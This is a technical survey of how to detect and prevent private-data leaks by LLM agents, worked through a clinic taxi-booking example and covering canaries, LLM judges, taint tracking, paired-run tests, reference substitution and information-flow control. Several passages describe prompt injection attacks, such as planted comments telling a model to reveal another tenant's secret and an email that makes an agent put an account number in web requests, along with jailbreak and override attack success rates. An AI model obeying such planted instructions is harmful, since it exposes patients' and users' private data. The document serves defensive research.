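A canary is a unique made-up value planted in test data. The developer gives a test patient an insurance number that exists nowhere else, runs the booking, and searches everything the taxi firm received. A match almost certainly means the number came from the record, because a model is very unlikely to invent the same one. The developer still has to compare the match with the allowed set, since a canary in the address field is supposed to appear in the booking.

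*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends made-up names, addresses and record numbers in realistic formats. El Yagoubi and colleagues used obvious marker strings as canaries in AgentLeak and suspect that models have learned not to repeat such strings, so realism may matter.

A canary in the output proves a leak in that run, but its absence does not rule out a paraphrased leak, as *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out. The leak may also occur only with a request that nobody tried. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained models on planted secrets and tried 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of model and secret, at least one prompt produced a leak. Trying only 256 of those prompts, chosen at random, would miss every leak in about 41% of these combinations.

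A format search looks for text with a known structure, so it can also find data that nobody planted. Card numbers, for example, have a standard length and a final digit calculated from the others. But other text can have the same structure. In an example from El Yagoubi and colleagues, the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321 contains what looks like an American social security number.

Feng and Stiller tested a detector that was given only the format of their secrets. It caught every leak, but only 6,426 of the 11,400 outputs it flagged (56%) contained the right secret. The others contained a string of the right kind with the wrong value. In the clinic, a developer could avoid most such errors by comparing each match with the patient's record, but neither method would find the phrase "weak after treatment".

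### Asking a model to judge meaning

A language model can judge whether a message reveals a sensitive fact by paraphrasing it. AgentLeak combines such a judge with canary and format searches. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested the combination on 1,000 short segments of recorded runs.

In the table, recall is the share of real leaks that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real leaks. The false positive rate is the share of clean segments that the method flags.

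| Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 0.080 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Canaries and formats | 0.180 | 0.989 | 0.2% |
| Model judge alone | 0.926 | 0.941 | 6.2% |
| All three | 0.934 | 0.952 | 4.8% |

Canary matching produced no false positives but found only 8% of the leaks, partly because many of AgentLeak's sensitive values are ordinary facts with no canary in them. Models also reworded what they disclosed, for example by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code. Exact matching only detects values that a model or harness copies verbatim.

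The judge missed some medical facts that a model had paraphrased without naming the diagnosis. Its false positive rate is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 4.8% for the judge alone, while the table gives 6.2%. The text may be right, since adding two more detectors should not reduce false positives if the pipeline flags whatever any of them finds.

The judge scores each segment and flags it if the score reaches a threshold the developer chooses. On 200 other segments, raising this threshold from 0.72 to 0.85 reduced false positives from 4.8% to 1.2% but increased the share of missed leaks from 7.4% to 21.3%.

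Replacing the judge made less difference. Three models that judged the same 240 segments had false positive rates between 4.1% and 5.6% and missed between 6.9% and 8.1% of leaks. All three could still make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The combined pipeline's precision of 0.952 depends on how common leaks are in the test. The figures in the table imply that about half of the 1,000 segments contained a leak. In a working clinic, the share would probably be much lower.

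Suppose 2% of segments leak, and the clinic checks 10,000 of them. The pipeline's results would be:

- It flags 187 of the 200 real leaks (93.4%).
- It also flags about 470 of the 9,800 clean segments (4.8%).
- It therefore flags 657 segments, or about 6.6% of the total.
- Only 187 of the 657 flags, or about 28%, are right.

The pipeline works as well as before, but there are now 49 clean segments for every leak, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. A domain expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks sampled from AgentLeak's results because most of its runs contained a leak, which left fewer clean segments to flag by mistake.

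A person should therefore check a judge's flag before the clinic treats it as a leak. Reviewers would read more than three segments for each real leak they confirmed, and if the patients are real, each reading exposes private data to another person. Reviewers could check canary matches first, since those only need to be compared with the allowed set.

The higher threshold would reduce the work. With the error rates from the 200 segments, the judge alone would raise about 275 flags instead of 655, and 57% would be right instead of 28%. But it would miss 43 leaks instead of 15.

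A reviewer who read only the flagged segments would not find the 13 leaks that the full pipeline missed. Those leaks are among 9,343 unflagged segments, so someone sampling those segments at random would read about 720 for each leak found.

The clinic also should not report 6.6% as its leak rate. It can correct the figure if it knows the detector's recall R and false positive rate F:

true rate = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

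With the pipeline's figures, this is (6.57% − 4.8%) / (93.4% − 4.8%), which gives the original 2%. But if the false positive rate were 6.2%, the same flags would give a leak rate of only 0.4%. When leaks are rare, a small error in F can change the estimate severalfold.

### Tracking data from source to sink

The methods described so far examine each message separately. Taint tracking, long used in security analysis, instead labels data at its source and follows the label to see whether the data reaches a sink. In an ordinary program, the label can be copied along with the value. A model writes new text, so the label does not carry over to its output. Labelling everything the model writes after reading the patient's record would mark every later booking as containing the diagnosis, whether or not it does.

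Cai, Wen and colleagues built NeuroTaint (*Ghost in the Agent*, 2026) to reconstruct the missing links from the log of a finished run. They designed it mainly to detect attacks, so its sources are tools that may return untrusted content and its sinks are tools that can do harm. A clinic could use the same approach to detect leaks by listing the patient lookup as a source and the taxi booking as a sink.

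When a source returns data, NeuroTaint attaches a label that records where the data came from. At each later sink call, it compares the labelled data with what the agent is sending, in up to four ways:

1. It searches for a canary that it added to the source's output.
2. It measures how much text the two share in the same order, which catches partial copies.
3. It uses embeddings to compare their meanings, which can catch a paraphrase.
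4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each one, because a single sentence about dialysis could get lost in a long record.

Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. Suppose the agent reads that the patient has dialysis and books her return trip for four hours later. The booking contains nothing from the diagnosis field, but the diagnosis determined the time. When the four comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source's output with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call, though the prediction may be wrong. In the clinic example, the placeholder would have to replace only the diagnosis, because the agent could not book a taxi without the address.

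NeuroTaint keeps its labels after a session ends. If the agent stores a note that the patient is tired after dialysis, the label goes into memory with the note. When another session retrieves the note a month later, NeuroTaint restores the label and can then trace a booking back to the original lookup. Retrieving the note alone does not raise an alarm, because the data has not yet reached a sink.

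### How accurate NeuroTaint is

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from the source reached or influenced the sink. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. FIDES, a system that relies mainly on labels and known paths between tools, had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540.

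The table shows how many flows each system found in the main groups of scenarios.

| How the data reached the sink | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the action only | 40 | 37 | 17 |

This comparison favours NeuroTaint, because TaintBench measures the task that NeuroTaint was designed for. FIDES is designed to control flows while an agent runs, and it treats a path between a source and a sink as strong evidence of a flow. On two older benchmarks that measure unsafe actions, the systems scored almost the same.

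NeuroTaint normally uses a threshold of 0.60 to decide whether two texts are similar in meaning, but the paper reports a stricter threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those are the scenarios with no flow to find, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms, but a clinic could not do the same because it would not know in advance which runs were safe.

Even so, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the outgoing text only shared a topic with the source, compared with 2 of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. A kidney clinic's messages are nearly all on the same few topics, so NeuroTaint's precision could be lower there than it was overall in this test.

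NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model refusing suspicious actions before any data reached a sink. Scenarios with such refusals still counted as containing a flow, so the lower figure does not mean that NeuroTaint missed nearly half of the flows that occurred.

A second model can remove some false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged in the main test and decided which actions to block as unsafe. It rejected all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

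### Changing the secret and comparing two runs

Another way to find a leak is to change the secret and see whether anything changes for the recipient. The property behind this test is noninterference, which He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, credit to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. Let c be everything the task needs, and let s and s′ be two possible values of the secret. An observer who should not learn the secret must see the same thing either way:

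View(c, s) and View(c, s′) have the same probability distribution.

To test this, the clinic's developer runs the booking twice with the same name, address and appointment time, but the diagnosis is kidney failure in the first run and a sprained wrist in the second. If only the first run produces a message asking the driver to allow extra time, and the model's choices were not random, the diagnosis must have affected the message. The developer does not need to know in advance which words might reveal the diagnosis. The test can also detect a leak through an action, such as scheduling the return trip for a different time.

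*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of an attack in which an agent reads an account number and then an email with a planted instruction. In two runs that differ only in the account number, the agent requests different web addresses, each containing that run's number. Anyone who can see the requests can tell the runs apart.

He and colleagues used paired runs to measure what a judge misses. A shopping agent knew private facts about its user, and the shop's assistant asked about the customer's circumstances. For each task, the researchers wrote a second version with the same shopping needs but different private facts. A model that saw only what the shop saw then had to choose which set of facts was true. Its score, called the distinguishing advantage, is 0 for guessing and 100 for always being right:

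advantage = 100 × |2p − 1|, where p is the share of correct choices.

In the harder version of the task, an agent with no privacy protection gave the observer an advantage of 80.9, meaning the observer was right about 90% of the time. Among the pairs in which a judge had found no sensitive details, the advantage was still 67.2, or about 84% correct. The agent often replaced a private fact with a vaguer phrase, such as "a personal transition" for a spouse's gender transition. A judge that looks for stated facts can therefore overlook a lot of leakage, though the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the figures may not hold for stronger ones.

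A paired test can also miss leaks. If the clinic compared dialysis with chemotherapy, the agent might write "weak after treatment" in both runs, and the test would show no difference even though both notes reveal a serious illness. He and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing about half of the private facts with ordinary ones and the rest with sensitive facts of a different kind.

Some differences are too subtle to see in any one pair. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* that a secret in a model's context slightly changes the probabilities of the model's outputs on unrelated tasks. No text search would detect this change.

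### Why random outputs complicate the comparison

A live model can give different outputs for the same input. If only one of two bookings asks for extra time, the cause may be the diagnosis or chance variation in the model's wording. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured this variation in a benchmark of attacks on agents. When they repeated identical runs through the companies' own services, the result changed in 13.8% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. They studied whether attacks succeed, not whether secrets leak, but a paired test for leaks faces the same problem.

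Some leaks appear only when the developer runs each version many times and compares how often the agent takes a given action in each. Counting how often the two runs differ may miss them. Suppose the agent asks for extra time in 60% of bookings for dialysis patients and 50% of bookings for patients with a sprained wrist. A dialysis booking and a wrist booking will then differ half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), but so will two wrist bookings (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5).

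Turning off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, removes much but not all of this variation. Bounite and Iklassov found that two servers with identical settings disagreed on up to 116 of 397 cases. On a single server with repeatable outputs, changing a random seed in the benchmark's software altered up to 17% of an agent's results, because the seed changed the order in which the agent saw its tools. A paired test therefore has to use the same server and tool order in both runs.

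A scripted model returns the same outputs in both runs, so it cannot be the source of any difference between them. In the clinic example, it would request the patient lookup and then hand the trip to the booking agent, whatever the diagnosis. If the context that the harness builds for the booking agent changes with the diagnosis, the harness has exposed the diagnosis to that agent. If the message to the taxi firm changes, the harness has leaked the diagnosis to the firm. One differing pair of runs proves either fault, provided the developer also fixes anything else that varies between runs, such as the time and random identifiers. The test cannot show whether a live model would have mentioned the diagnosis, because the scripted model cannot react to it.

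## Repairs that keep data from reaching the model or the next agent

Once a test has shown where the diagnosis leaks, the surest repair is to stop supplying it there. A model that never receives the diagnosis can reveal or hint at it only by guessing it or working it out from other data. The developer can check the repair by reading the context the harness built, without predicting what the model will write.

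### Removing a value or telling the model not to use it

In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay compared these two approaches in three games. In the confidentiality game, a user asks about one tenant's documents, but the context also includes another tenant's record containing a canary. A planted comment tells the model to reveal the canary. In the other two games, planted text tries to make the model print a marker or choose a forbidden tool. They paired every attack with a control that had the same request and permitted material but no planted text. The controls show how often a model produces the canary unprompted, and whether a defence works only by making the model refuse everything.

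They ran eight cases of each game on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the results of the confidentiality game, with 16 attacked runs for each defence.

| Defence | Change to the context | Canary still visible | Canary leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16 | 3 |
| Delimiters | Marks outside text as data, not instructions | 16 | 9 |
| Filter | Replaces lines that look like hostile instructions | 16 | 2 |
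| Tool gate | Removes the names of forbidden tools | 16 | 3 |
| Provenance gate | Removes the other tenant's secret | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | Applies all of these | 0 | 0 |

With so few runs, chance could explain why delimiters did worse than no defence. In the forbidden-tool game they helped a little, reducing violations from 15 of 16 runs to 11. The zeros are more dependable because the model had no canary to copy. Alpay and Alpay express the overall risk as

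risk = q × p_open + (1 − q) × p_closed

Here q is the share of cases in which the secret is still visible to the model, p_open is the chance of a leak in those cases, and p_closed is the chance that the model produces the secret without having seen it. Suppose the clinic removes insurance numbers but misses 5% of them because staff typed them into a notes field. If the model repeats a number 60% of the time when it is visible, and never produces the right number without seeing it, 3% of bookings will leak one.

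An instruction to the model can lower only p_open, and the developer has to measure the effect again for each new model. It can still be worth including, since in Fu and Fu's tests a privacy instruction greatly reduced leakage from much stronger models, though they completed fewer tasks. Removing data lowers q, but only to the extent that the harness can identify what to remove. The benchmark labelled every record with its tenant, whereas a real system may mislabel a document or mix two tenants' data in one passage.

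### Where the clinic can remove data

The clinic can remove data at several points between the patient's record and the taxi firm.

| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool output | The lookup returns all five fields | The lookup returns name, address and time |
| Filtered history | The booking agent gets the request, the lookup result and the first agent's messages | The booking agent gets only the first agent's messages |
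| Typed handoff | "Taxi from home address, Thursday, for dialysis at 9:00" | A form with name, address and time |
| Opaque reference | The model sees insurance number 4417-QX-902 | The model sees INSURANCE_1 |
| Partitioned store | A search for kidney unit trips returns several patients' notes | The search returns this patient's notes |
| Deletion after use | The session's history and files keep the full record | The clinic keeps a date and a confirmation number |

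Narrowing the lookup is the most effective repair, because it also protects the handoff, the history and the logs. But it takes engineering work. The clinic needs one lookup for taxis and another for letters to specialists, and a developer has to change the taxi lookup when a patient needs a wheelchair-accessible car.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* shows a document tool with an optional parameter that specifies which fields to return. This helps only if the harness or the server sets the limit, since a model that chooses the fields can select all five. The same post describes agents that write short programs to process tool results, so a model might see only 5 rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. The other rows stay out of the model's context, but the program could still send a whole record to the taxi firm. Running these programs also requires an isolated environment, resource limits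 and monitoring.

Filtering the history is less work than writing new tools, but it can remove too much or too little. If the lookup agent didn't repeat the address, the booking agent has to look it up, which takes another call and may return the whole record. *GapLeak* (2026) bases its test scenarios on a similar gap. A web agent receives a summary of only task-related material, the website requests a field that the summary lacks, and other data the agent can access contains that field. A filtered history therefore protects the diagnosis only if the booking agent's own tools can't return it.

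A typed handoff can limit how the next agent uses the data as well as which fields it gets. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a contract with six parts to each message: its purpose, its recipient, the allowed fields, how long they remain valid, where the recipient may send them, and whether it may store them. For the taxi, the contract would name the booking agent, list three fields, allow forwarding only to the taxi firm, forbid storage, and expire once the firm confirms. Any message derived from this one can have tighter terms but not looser ones. The drawback is that a typed handoff has no place for a useful fact that its designer didn't foresee, such as a broken lift at the patient's home.

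Partitioning memory by patient also stops the agent from reusing general facts across patients. If it learns from one patient's booking that drivers should use the north entrance, it can't use that fact for other patients unless someone puts it in a shared store. Each entry in the shared store needs a check that it reveals nothing about the patient it came from.

Deleting data limits how long a mistake can do harm. Once the taxi firm confirms the booking, the harness can delete the session's history, working files and reference table. The agent must then look the patient up again if she calls to change the trip, and the clinic has less evidence of what happened if she complains about the booking. Deletion also doesn't affect anything the taxi firm has already received.

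### References in place of values

Sometimes a tool needs a value that the model doesn't need to see. To claim the taxi fare from the patient's insurer, the claims tool needs her insurance number, but the model only has to show where it goes. The harness can show the model INSURANCE_1, keep the real number in a private table, and swap it in when the model calls the claims tool. It must also check the tool's reply, which may contain the number. *AOHP* (2026) builds this into an operating system, where a trusted component fills in the real value and returns another placeholder if the result is still sensitive.

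Models can complete far more tasks when placeholders preserve the format of the data they replace. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) tested four models on 200 workflow tasks. When generic labels replaced file paths and passwords, each model completed only 2.5% of the tasks. SlotGuard instead keeps each path's folder structure and file type, and replaces passwords with false ones in the same format. With it, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks, compared with 93.5% to 100% with the real data. The basic rewriting added a negligible delay of about 14 microseconds per turn.

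Restoring the real values after masking can keep more of the model's output usable. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, had a remote model write database queries about hospital patients, using earlier queries as examples. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no protection, 78.5% of trials sent a protected value to the model's provider. Permanent masking reduced this to 0.3%, but only 59% of the queries ran. When the harness replaced just the sensitive part of each example and restored the real values locally, exposure was 1.0% and 92% of the queries ran.

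Replacing whole fields hid the surrounding structure that the model needed. The model answered 52% of the hospital questions correctly with this method, compared with 84% when the harness replaced only the sensitive parts. In a shopping task, however, whole-field replacement exposed protected values in 0.7% of trials, while the finer method exposed them in 7% to 12%. A developer who uses the finer method has to accept that the software will sometimes choose the wrong words to hide.

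### SecureClaw: an agent that never holds the raw record

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, apply references to a whole agent system. They assume that an attacker may control the runtime, the part of the system that calls the model, plans the work and holds the agent's memory. Separate trusted components hold the real data and carry out external actions. In the clinic, a booking would work like this:

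1. The lookup returns the patient's record to a trusted gateway. The gateway stores the record and gives the runtime references such as NAME_7 and ADDRESS_7, with a short summary for planning.
2. The model proposes a booking that contains the references.
3. A policy engine checks the complete request, including who is asking and who will receive the data, and approves exactly that request.
4. A trusted executor verifies the approval, replaces the references with the real name and address, and contacts the taxi firm.

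If the runtime changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches and the executor refuses it. Each reference also has an expiry time and a list of destinations that may receive the real value.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentLeak's 496 attacked scenarios with GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, 94.0% of scenarios leaked through the final output, messages between agents or shared memory. SecureClaw reduced this to 3.2%, or 16 scenarios, 15 of which leaked through the final output. A smaller test with 24 attacked scenarios showed that the references stopped the leaks through messages and memory. Neither leaked when references were used, even when the researchers turned off the executor's check on actions. When they removed the references and kept the check, messages leaked in 5 scenarios and memory in 2.

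With this protection, agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The local policy check added only about 15 milliseconds.

The planning summary is the weak point. Fixed rules keep up to eight items from each list or record and the first 512 characters of each text field, and replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens. Ma and Schmid compared summaries of 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place. The summaries differed in 35 pairs, including every pair whose inputs differed in the first 512 characters of free text. If a patient's record begins with a note about dialysis, the gateway could protect the diagnosis field and still reveal the diagnosis to the model through the summary.

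### Repairing an application before it goes into use

A developer with an existing application may not want to rebuild it around a gateway. Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, built a pipeline that scans an application's source code, changes it and tests the result. They describe a leakage path as a sequence

ℓ = ⟨s, v₁, …, vₖ, σ⟩

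where s is a sensitive source, σ is a sink, and each v is a point the data passes through. In the clinic, one path runs from the patient lookup through the first agent's context, the handoff and the second agent's context to the taxi booking. Each point has a label with one bit for each kind of sensitive data, such as personal details or credentials. A point inherits every bit set at the points that feed into it.

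The scan begins with ordinary program analysis, which finds the agents, their prompts, the tools each can call and the memory each can read. It rates tool parameters by how much information they can hold, so a free-text notes field rates higher than a date, and it marks tools that send data outside. A language model then reads these findings, assigns the sensitivity labels and looks for risks that the code structure doesn't show, such as a handoff that presents data as an instruction. The scan produces a ranked list of paths with their locations in the code.

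The pipeline makes five kinds of change. It can

- rewrite prompts to mark outside text as data and forbid disclosure,
- reduce memory and tool results to what the next agent needs,
- separate planning from execution with a typed handoff,
- restrict each agent's tools and their parameters, and
- strip sensitive data from outgoing requests.

The prompt rewrites leave the data visible to the model, as do the delimiters in *AgentSecBench*. The other changes can remove the data or stop it from getting out.

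The pipeline validates the changes by running the application on ordinary tasks and on attacks that a language model writes for each path. The attack generator is told which secret to extract and uses its failed attempts to improve later ones. The pipeline sends successful attacks and broken tasks back to the repair stage for up to ten rounds, and each round repeats the attacks that worked before.

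Shukla and colleagues tried the pipeline on five applications. The table gives the success rates of three kinds of attack before the repairs, the highest rate for any kind afterwards, and the share of ordinary tasks that each repaired application completed. Before the repairs, all five completed every ordinary task.

| Application | Jailbreak, before | Override, before | Pressure, before | Highest, after | Ordinary tasks, after |
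|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 15.3% | 34.7% | 0% | 100% |
| HR assistant | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.0% | 0% | 76.9% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% | 11.4% | 26.7% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Trip planner | 7.2% | 18.9% | 44.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Network monitor | 10.3% | 13.2% | 58.4% | 7.4% | 91.0% |

Jailbreaks try to get around the agent's rules, overrides try to replace its instructions, and pressure attacks invoke urgency or danger. Direct requests for protected data failed even before the repairs. The paper calculates its headline 91% reduction for the network monitor by adding up the rates for the separate kinds of attack. For pressure attacks alone, the reduction was 87%. The paper gives two figures for the network monitor's ordinary tasks, 91.0% and 100%.

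The HR assistant could no longer complete nearly a quarter of its ordinary tasks. It works in a fixed sequence, so a change that removes too much at an early stage affects every later stage. When the researchers skipped the scan and applied every kind of change everywhere, the assistant completed only 64.2% of its tasks and still leaked in 29.7% of attacks. Without the validation stage, attack success rates in the five applications ranged from 2.8% to 20.4%.

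The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because the same kind of generated attack guided the repairs, and the process stops once no attack succeeds and no ordinary task breaks. On AgentDojo, a more independent check, the pipeline raised task success under attack from 37.0% to 72.2% and resistance to attacks from 66.7% to 74.1% compared with the benchmark's built-in defence, though resistance fell from 100% to 80% in the Slack tasks. The context and handoff changes should also reduce accidental leaks like the clinic's, but the study did not measure that.

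### Allowed sets that nobody wrote down

The pipeline's labels don't show which fields the clinic should remove. The address and the diagnosis are both personal details, so they set the same bit, but the taxi firm needs only the address. The pipeline leaves that decision to a language model, which has to infer the allowed fields from the code and the prompts.

*ToolMinimize* tests a simpler way to infer one. Li and Xu built software that intercepts each tool call and removes or generalises private data the tool doesn't seem to need. If the tool's developer hasn't listed the necessary fields, the software assumes that only the required fields are necessary. For the clinic's booking tool, this rule correctly keeps the name, address and time and deletes the private data in the optional notes, including the diagnosis. But it would also delete a note that the patient uses a wheelchair, which the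 clinic may need.

On 25 public tool specifications without such lists, the software reduced its own measure of privacy cost by 79.0%. That measure uses the same assumption about optional fields as the software, so the result can't show whether the assumption was right. Two other tests are more informative. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, four failed, all because the software had removed an address that a map tool needed. On 50 scenarios outside their own set, only 60% of the rewritten calls were valid and kept everything the scenario defined as necessary.

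A language model can check whether each value is essential to the task. This helps with free text and lets through the addresses a map needs, but it adds about 0.8 seconds to each call. The model also only estimates what the task needs, and its estimate can't account for the clinic's promise to a particular patient not to share her phone number.

Software is better at recognising sensitive data than at deciding who may have it. Ma and Schmid tested a detector that read field names, data types and each task's written privacy instruction. It found 99.2% of the protected fields, but in 117 of 996 tasks it missed at least one. When the researchers deliberately left about 1% of protected fields unmarked, 3.6% of attacked scenarios leaked a protected value. Leaving 20% unmarked raised this to 17.1%. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive did little damage, because the executor could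 still restore them.

A developer can therefore let software replace more values than necessary with references, but a person should decide which destinations may receive the real values. Automatic repair can draft the list of destinations, though the failed map tasks are a good reason to have someone who knows the work check it. The list has to be accurate, because in *Facts Without Rules*, leaks returned as Wang and colleagues added errors to their audience lists. They leave extracting such lists automatically as an open problem. Xu and colleagues' system picks the least risky sufficient message from options the application's developer wrote, and they don't claim that it finds the smallest possible disclosure. If every option mentions the diagnosis, the chosen one will too.

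### Data the task needs, and facts that follow from it

None of these repairs can remove data that the recipient needs. The driver must know where to take the patient, and if the destination is the kidney unit, the booking reveals roughly what a diagnosis field would. Li and Xu found the same conflict in map requests, where the sensitive place may be the one the user wants to reach. The clinic could send the taxi to the hospital's main entrance instead, but a patient who is weak after dialysis would have to walk farther.

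Allowed data can also reveal a fact over time. Xu and colleagues note that removing words such as "medical" from a person's schedule may not help, because the pattern of unavailable times can still suggest the reason. Regular taxi bookings have the same effect. References don't fully hide such patterns from a model's provider either, because they show how many values of each type there are and when a value repeats, as Li and colleagues note. Using new references for each session makes bookings harder to connect, but Xia and Park warn that the surrounding text can still link the bookings.

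One repair is to limit how much a recipient can learn in total. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each message adds to the risk that someone will infer a secret, and withhold messages that would push the total risk over a budget. This suits optional disclosures, such as a reason for rescheduling a meeting, but not necessary ones. A clinic that books rides for a dialysis patient can't stop when the budget runs out, because she needs every ride.

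## Repairs that check each flow while the agent runs

The clinic can't remove the diagnosis from every workflow, because its agents also write to the patient's kidney specialist, who needs it. Suppose the taxi firm takes bookings by email, so the same email tool reaches both the firm and the specialist. The harness then has to check whether each message's text may go to its recipient. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and blocking flows that the labels forbid. Taint tracking for detection follows similar labels, but in the record of a finished run, after the email has been sent.

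### Checking the clinic's email

A label can list the people who may read an item, as in the system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. The clinic's labels might be:

| Data | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Name, address, appointment time | Clinic, taxi firm, specialist |
| Diagnosis | Clinic, specialist |
| Insurance number | Clinic, insurer |

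The check then has four steps:

1. The harness labels data at the source. Each field of the patient's record arrives with its set of permitted readers.
2. The harness combines labels when data mix. Only someone who may read every ingredient may read the result, so the new set is the intersection of the old ones: S(x, y) = S(x) ∩ S(y). A sentence that contains the address and the diagnosis has the readers {clinic, specialist}.
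3. The harness compares this set S with the recipients R. The email may go only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.
4. The harness allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

An email that gives the taxi firm the address and the diagnosis fails at step 3, but the same email sent to the specialist passes. The sets resemble the audience lists in *Facts Without Rules*, but software enforces the sets, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model follows them.

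Costa and colleagues built this check into FIDES, a research system from Microsoft. FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data becomes untrusted. To stop prompt injections, a FIDES rule can forbid important actions whenever the decision to act drew on untrusted text, such as an email from outside.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool call that sends data out if it satisfies either of the two rules, on the reasoning that a disclosure chosen in a trusted context is probably deliberate. But the clinic's accidental leak happened in a trusted context, since everything the model read came from the receptionist and the clinic's own database. The clinic should therefore apply the reader check to every outgoing message, even in a trusted context.

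### Label creep

Nobody can tell from a model's output exactly which inputs shaped it. The cautious solution is to give each output the combined label of everything in the context. Once all five fields are in the context, only the clinic may read the output. The harness would then block a correct booking that contains only the name, address and time. It would also block a letter to the specialist about the diagnosis, because the context includes an insurance number that the specialist may not read. This is label creep, in which one sensitive item restricts everything the agent does afterwards.

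Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks to measure how the checks affect task completion. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

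The checks stopped every attack that broke the rules, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without them. But with the checks on, the basic agent could complete only a fifth of its Slack tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where many tools could run in an untrusted context anyway. Most of the restrictions in this trial came from untrusted text rather than secrets, so a clinic's losses could be quite different. FIDES also does better with a better model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

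Dividing the work among agents can limit label creep, because each agent has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and had each agent keep the most restrictive label it had encountered. They measured the share of calls that ran under a sensitive label.

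The fewest calls were restricted when agents could pass data directly to whichever agent needed it. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator picks up every label that passes through it. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the restrictions. Adding agents did too, but it also created more connections to monitor. No arrangement eliminated the restrictions, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as a controlled exception that permits a specified release of sensitive information.

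### Variables, isolated calls and approved exceptions

FIDES uses variables, which work much like SecureClaw's references, to keep restrictive labels out of the context. When a tool returns a field whose label is stricter than the context's, the model sees only a variable's name, and the harness checks the label when it fills in the value. An email with the variables for the name, address and time would pass, but one that also included the diagnosis variable would fail.

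Sometimes the agent needs to know what a variable contains. Suppose a variable holds a note from the record that reads "uses a wheelchair, weak after dialysis", and the agent must decide which car to order. It could open the variable, but the note's label would then restrict the rest of the session. FIDES can instead send the note to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that keeps the note's label.

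The harness can also limit the form of the answer. If the question is whether the patient needs an accessible car and the answer must be yes or no, it carries at most one bit of information. A policy can declassify that bit so the main agent can see it. The clinic would have to approve the question as well, because even a yes-or-no answer can be sensitive, as with "does she have kidney failure?" Costa and colleagues left limited answers out of the version of FIDES they tested, so the figures in the table don't measure the effect of limiting answers.

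CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, also 2025) separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. One model plans the work from the user's request, a second handles untrusted data in isolation, and a custom Python interpreter enforces the rules on each tool call. Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, while FIDES lets the agent look inside a variable and accept the restrictions that follow. CaMeL would therefore suit a fixed sequence such as "look up the patient, then book" but would be awkward for "read her messages and do whatever she asks".

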